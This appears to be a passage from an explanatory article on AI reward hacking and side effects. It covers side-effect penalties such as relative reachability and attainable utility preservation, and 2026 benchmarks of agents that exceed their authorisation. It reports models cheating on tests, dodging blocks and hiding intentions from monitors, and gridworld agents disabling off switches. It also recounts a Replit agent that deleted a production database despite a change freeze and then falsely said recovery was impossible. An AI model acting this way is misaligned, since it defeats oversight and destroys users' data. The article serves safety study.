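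Making tests good enough is difficult. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests without changing them restored their performance but left other ways to cheat. Language models that reviewed the attempts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems, but 42 to 65 per cent on software repairs. In one case, the reviewer accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that a change contradicting the task was needed for compatibility with older software.

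Blocking one way to cheat can also lead a model to try another. Rogero reports that when the developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get round the block. Thaman found that models which did not cheat on standard tasks might do so on harder versions. *Reward hacking* may therefore seem to disappear only because the test is too easy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because models can now reason about how people evaluate them.

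Developers can read a model's reasoning to catch cheating, but Rogero warns that punishing the model for what it writes there can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. Developers can also check the training environments for faults, but Xataka reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than its tools could check them. Warnings that needed human attention piled up, and reviewers dismissed some real faults as false alarms.

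## The robot and the vase: research on side effects

Besides gaming its tests, a program can do exactly what its designers measured and still wreck something they never thought about. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed both faults among five practical problems for machine learning. They thought that talk of superintelligence had made the discussion needlessly speculative, so they used the example of an office cleaning robot. Suppose the robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since its goal, like the paperclip maximiser's, gives no weight to anything else.

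The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. The designer would have to think of each kind of damage beforehand, like the rescuer who kept adding clauses to the wish. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls such lists of penalties labour-intensive and brittle.

Amodei and colleagues hoped for a more general solution. Different tasks often have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over the furniture. People have also arranged most rooms roughly as they like them, so an accidental change is more likely to do harm than good. They wrote that the designer really wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Nobody in 2016 knew how to give a robot common sense, and much of the research that followed was therefore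 on ways to penalise change itself.

The obvious penalty is for how much the room has changed since the start, but the robot would then try to prevent changes it didn't cause, like the robot that kept cutting back a growing tree. A better penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still. Standing still can also do damage, though, since a robot that stops suddenly while carrying something heavy may drop it. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. The standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes the robot can choose between, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for very little because it only offers a choice between two outcomes. A robot could also reduce its influence by smashing the vase, because it would no longer be able to choose whether to smash it later.

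### Counting what the robot can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. A robot can deliver its box without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out both, so they subtract a penalty from the reward:

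total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If β is about right, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot would save by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette. The penalty does not distinguish between breaking eggs and breaking a vase, so the robot breaks the eggs and spares the vase only because the omelette earns a larger reward.

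An earlier measure charged the robot for making one particular state of the world unreachable. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* looks at every state instead:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(now; *s*), 0)

The baseline is the state the robot's situation is compared with, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. In the simplest version, R(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the robot can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. In another version, R also gets smaller the longer the robot takes to get there.

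If a room holds 100 intact vases, the robot could bring about any combination of intact and broken vases by breaking the right ones. Once it breaks one vase, it can never again reach the half of the combinations in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all 100, only one combination is left and the penalty is almost 1, which is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

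### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, built on this idea. They penalise the robot for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes:

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

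R is the ordinary reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The first sum adds up the sizes of the changes, whether up or down, and the second puts them on a common scale. The designer chooses λ, which has the same role as β.

In a version of the vase example with invented numbers, the robot earns 1 for delivering the box and loses 0.01 per step. The direct route takes four steps, the last through the vase, and the detour takes six. The auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, keeping the floor clean and watering a plant by the window. If the robot does nothing, it could still earn 10 on each, or 30 in total. Breaking the vase cuts what it could earn to 0 for the flowers and 5 for the clean floor, a total change of 15, or 0.5 after dividing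 by 30. An ordinary step brings the robot slightly closer to some goals and takes it slightly further from others, which we can count as a change of 0.01 after dividing.

The direct route is then worth 0.96 − 0.53 × λ, and the detour 0.94 − 0.06 × λ.

| λ | Direct route | Detour | Standing still | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 0.01 | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0 | breaks the vase |
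| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | goes round |
| 20 | −9.64 | −0.26 | 0 | never moves |

Turner and colleagues used a default λ of 0.67, and they suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful. In this example, the robot would start taking the detour once λ fell to about 16, and it would not break the vase until λ fell below about 0.04.

The flowers example is too convenient, because a designer who thought of putting flowers in the vase could have mentioned the vase. Surprisingly, the goals could be random. Turner and colleagues made thirty auxiliary goals, each by giving every state of a small simulated world a random number between 0 and 1, though even five goals were enough. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and many random goals have their best state among those. Omohundro's point about resources helps the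 penalty work here, since taking a lot of them would change how well the robot could achieve almost any random goal.

This works only because the penalty counts gains as well as losses. In one test, an agent could disable its off switch before being shut down. Staying switched on makes it easier to achieve nearly everything, so agents that were penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Agents using the full version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) did not. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

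### The choice of baseline

Many of the early results come from gridworlds, tiny simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. They are useful mainly for showing how a reasonable penalty can go wrong.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but if its penalty measures change from the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as damage. Agents with this penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

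Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. In a second gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so this comparison counts an intact vase as a side effect. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put it back to break.

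Turner and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing for just that step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, when doing nothing would no longer save it. Both groups dealt with this by simulating what would happen after each choice if the agent then did nothing.

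The full AUP agent, given a perfect model of its small world, got the best possible outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. An agent using their version of relative reachability failed two. It disabled the off switch in one and put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt in the other. Turner and colleagues thought relative reachability would pass if it used their baseline and also penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of that baseline, and agents using either measure then behaved well in the sushi, vase and box-pushing worlds.

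Doing nothing can still cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent's effects are measured against that crash, spilling coffee all over the car doesn't count as a loss. The agent needs a better default, such as following the road, but nobody knew how to define one for every task.

### From dozens of states to billions

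Exact relative reachability requires calculating a value for every pair of states, which is practical only in a gridworld. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The game has billions of states, and the effects of one careless move can spread. An agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, while researchers measure how much it disturbs green cells that don't affect its reward.

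Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The AUP agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as an agent with no penalty in one task, 39 per cent in another, 63 per cent in a third and about 75 per cent in the last. It earned more reward than the unpenalised agent in two tasks, about the same in one and less in one. At high values of λ it stopped moving, like the robot in the bottom row of the table.

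A simple penalty for any change from the starting state did better than AUP at avoiding side effects in two of the three tasks where the environment did not change on its own. In the task where new cells kept appearing, it made the agent wander, usually without earning any reward. The results are encouraging for AUP, but the researchers tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, and AUP's penalty did not prevent damaging mistakes during training.

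### The vase as evidence

A penalty on side effects applies whether or not anyone cares about the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, noticed that the state of the room can be evidence of whether anyone does. If Alice has lived there for months and the vase still stands in the middle of the floor, she must have been walking round it.

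Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Alice cares about the vase, and that someone who didn't care would break it on half of their trips across the room. The vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten trips by such a person, but someone careful would almost certainly leave it intact. If it is still standing after Alice has made ten trips, the odds that she cares rise to about 1,000 to 1. The robot would learn much less from a worn patch on the carpet, because she would have walked on the carpet either way.

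Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers how Alice could have brought the room to its present state, infers the preferences that best explain that state, and adds them to the stated reward. In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase even though the stated reward had no penalty for breaking it. The method could also recognise wanted side effects. In one room, a toy train was still running and one of its two batteries had been used up, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and brought it the other battery. With relative reachability, the robot treated using the battery as damage and let the train stop when the stated reward didn't mention it.

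The method fails if the vase stands somewhere Alice had no reason to go. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot still considered both possibilities equally likely and broke it on the way to its own destination. Shah and colleagues also admitted to unrealistic assumptions. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and they had told it which features of the room to consider. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of this supplied knowledge with learned neural networks. In a physics simulator, their algorithm could reproduce a particular skill from a single snapshot of someone performing it.

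### Side effects on real computers

Language-model agents now work with people's files, calendars and email, where they can do a lot of unintended damage. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents do more than they were asked when the request is harmless and nobody is trying to trick them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, for example when two emails matched the description, even though the agents had been instructed to ask. It was 8.4 per cent on the other tasks. The benchmark counts all unauthorised changes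 equally, whether the agent adds an unwanted comment to a ticket or cancels a series of meetings.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials with programming agents. In a typical trial, the user asks the agent to quickly tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the company's passwords. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did more than the user had authorised, for three models inside four products.

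| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

The same model went too far 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a human check of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the verdicts that the model had gone too far. The rejected verdicts all came from one type of scenario.

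The highest figures come from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Four leading agents completed 95 per cent of the programming tasks on average, but in 58 per cent of all runs they completed the task and also did harm. One task was to write a script that added the contents of one file to another, without adding the same lines twice if the user ran it again. One agent prevented the duplicates by emptying the first file. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Chen and colleagues chose 150 tasks on which weaker agents had already done the job and caused the harm. But they show that stronger models often make the same mistakes as weaker ones.

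Some of these failures may come from incompetence rather than indifference. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tries to separate the two by counting only purposeful action towards a harmful outcome. A test that checks only the final state of the files can't distinguish them.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. Lemkin had foreseen the danger, though people often cite the case as an example of an unforeseen side effect. He had declared a freeze on changes, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another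 instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The robot breaks the vase because nobody mentioned it, whereas Lemkin's instructions covered the database and the agent disobeyed them. A more complete list of things to protect wouldn't have helped, nor would a better guess at his unstated wishes. A penalty for side effects might have helped, since deleting a database undermines many other goals, but so might simply blocking the agent's access to live data during the freeze.

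Nobody outside Replit can say with confidence why it happened. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour, given on request, is weak evidence. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he believed it, although The Stack found that Replit's own guide described a way to roll back database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces a press article, reports that Replit recovered the data. Recovery is not always so easy. Qu and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which another coding agent erased the database of the company PocketOS along with the backup stored beside it.

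### Does common sense replace the penalty?

Language models have learned from text much of the common sense that Amodei and colleagues wanted. A model asked to plan the box's route will usually suggest going around the vase. It can also distinguish necessary damage, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, from unnecessary damage, which the penalties could do only through the size of a reward. The evidence on how far this knowledge guides agents' actions is indirect.

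In most of the office tasks the agents changed nothing they shouldn't have, although the designers had built a trap into every one. An agent that cared only about finishing would probably have done worse. To test whether common sense was enough, Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed a paragraph that set out the limits of the user's permission. In Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent went too far rose from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller across the full set of 500 scenarios, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Stating the limits plainly still helps, though perhaps not by much in ordinary work.

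Common sense also can't supply facts about a particular user. A model can't learn from its training that an old file holds the only copy of a company's passwords. It can't infer much from the file's survival either, because a forgotten file, like the vase in the corner that Alice never walked past, would survive whether or not anyone valued it. A sensible person would ask before deleting it. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the other products, so asking may not hurt task completion much, although its figures exclude runs that took too long.

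Researchers are still developing penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a default action, but lets designers replace the auxiliary goals with any scoring function. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The scoring function could presumably be a language model's rating of how disruptive an action looks. The penalty would then include some common sense and not depend on the agent's restraint. But training an agent hard against those ratings would tend to find their mistakes, as training against a reward model does.
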